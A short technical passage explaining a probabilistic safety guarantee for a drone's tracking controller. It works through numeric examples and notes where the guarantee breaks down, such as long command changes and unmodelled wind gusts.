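Here δ is the accepted risk in the simplified model, e₀ is the initial tracking error and α is the share of the error that remains after each step. D is the total change in the commands over the run, β is how much error each unit of change adds, and L is how strongly tracking errors affect the robot's motion. With δ = 0.02, L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.1, β = 0.5, D = 1 and α = 0.5, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 86 per cent. If worn motors raise α to 0.8, that chance falls to 68 per cent.

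The team could measure α, β and e₀ with the drone tied to a bench, where a mistake would do little damage. But the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer and the commands keep changing. At D = 10, with the original motors, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee also assumes that the simplified model predicts the drone's movement correctly whenever tracking is perfect. A gust of wind that the model leaves out would break that assumption, however well the motors did on the bench.
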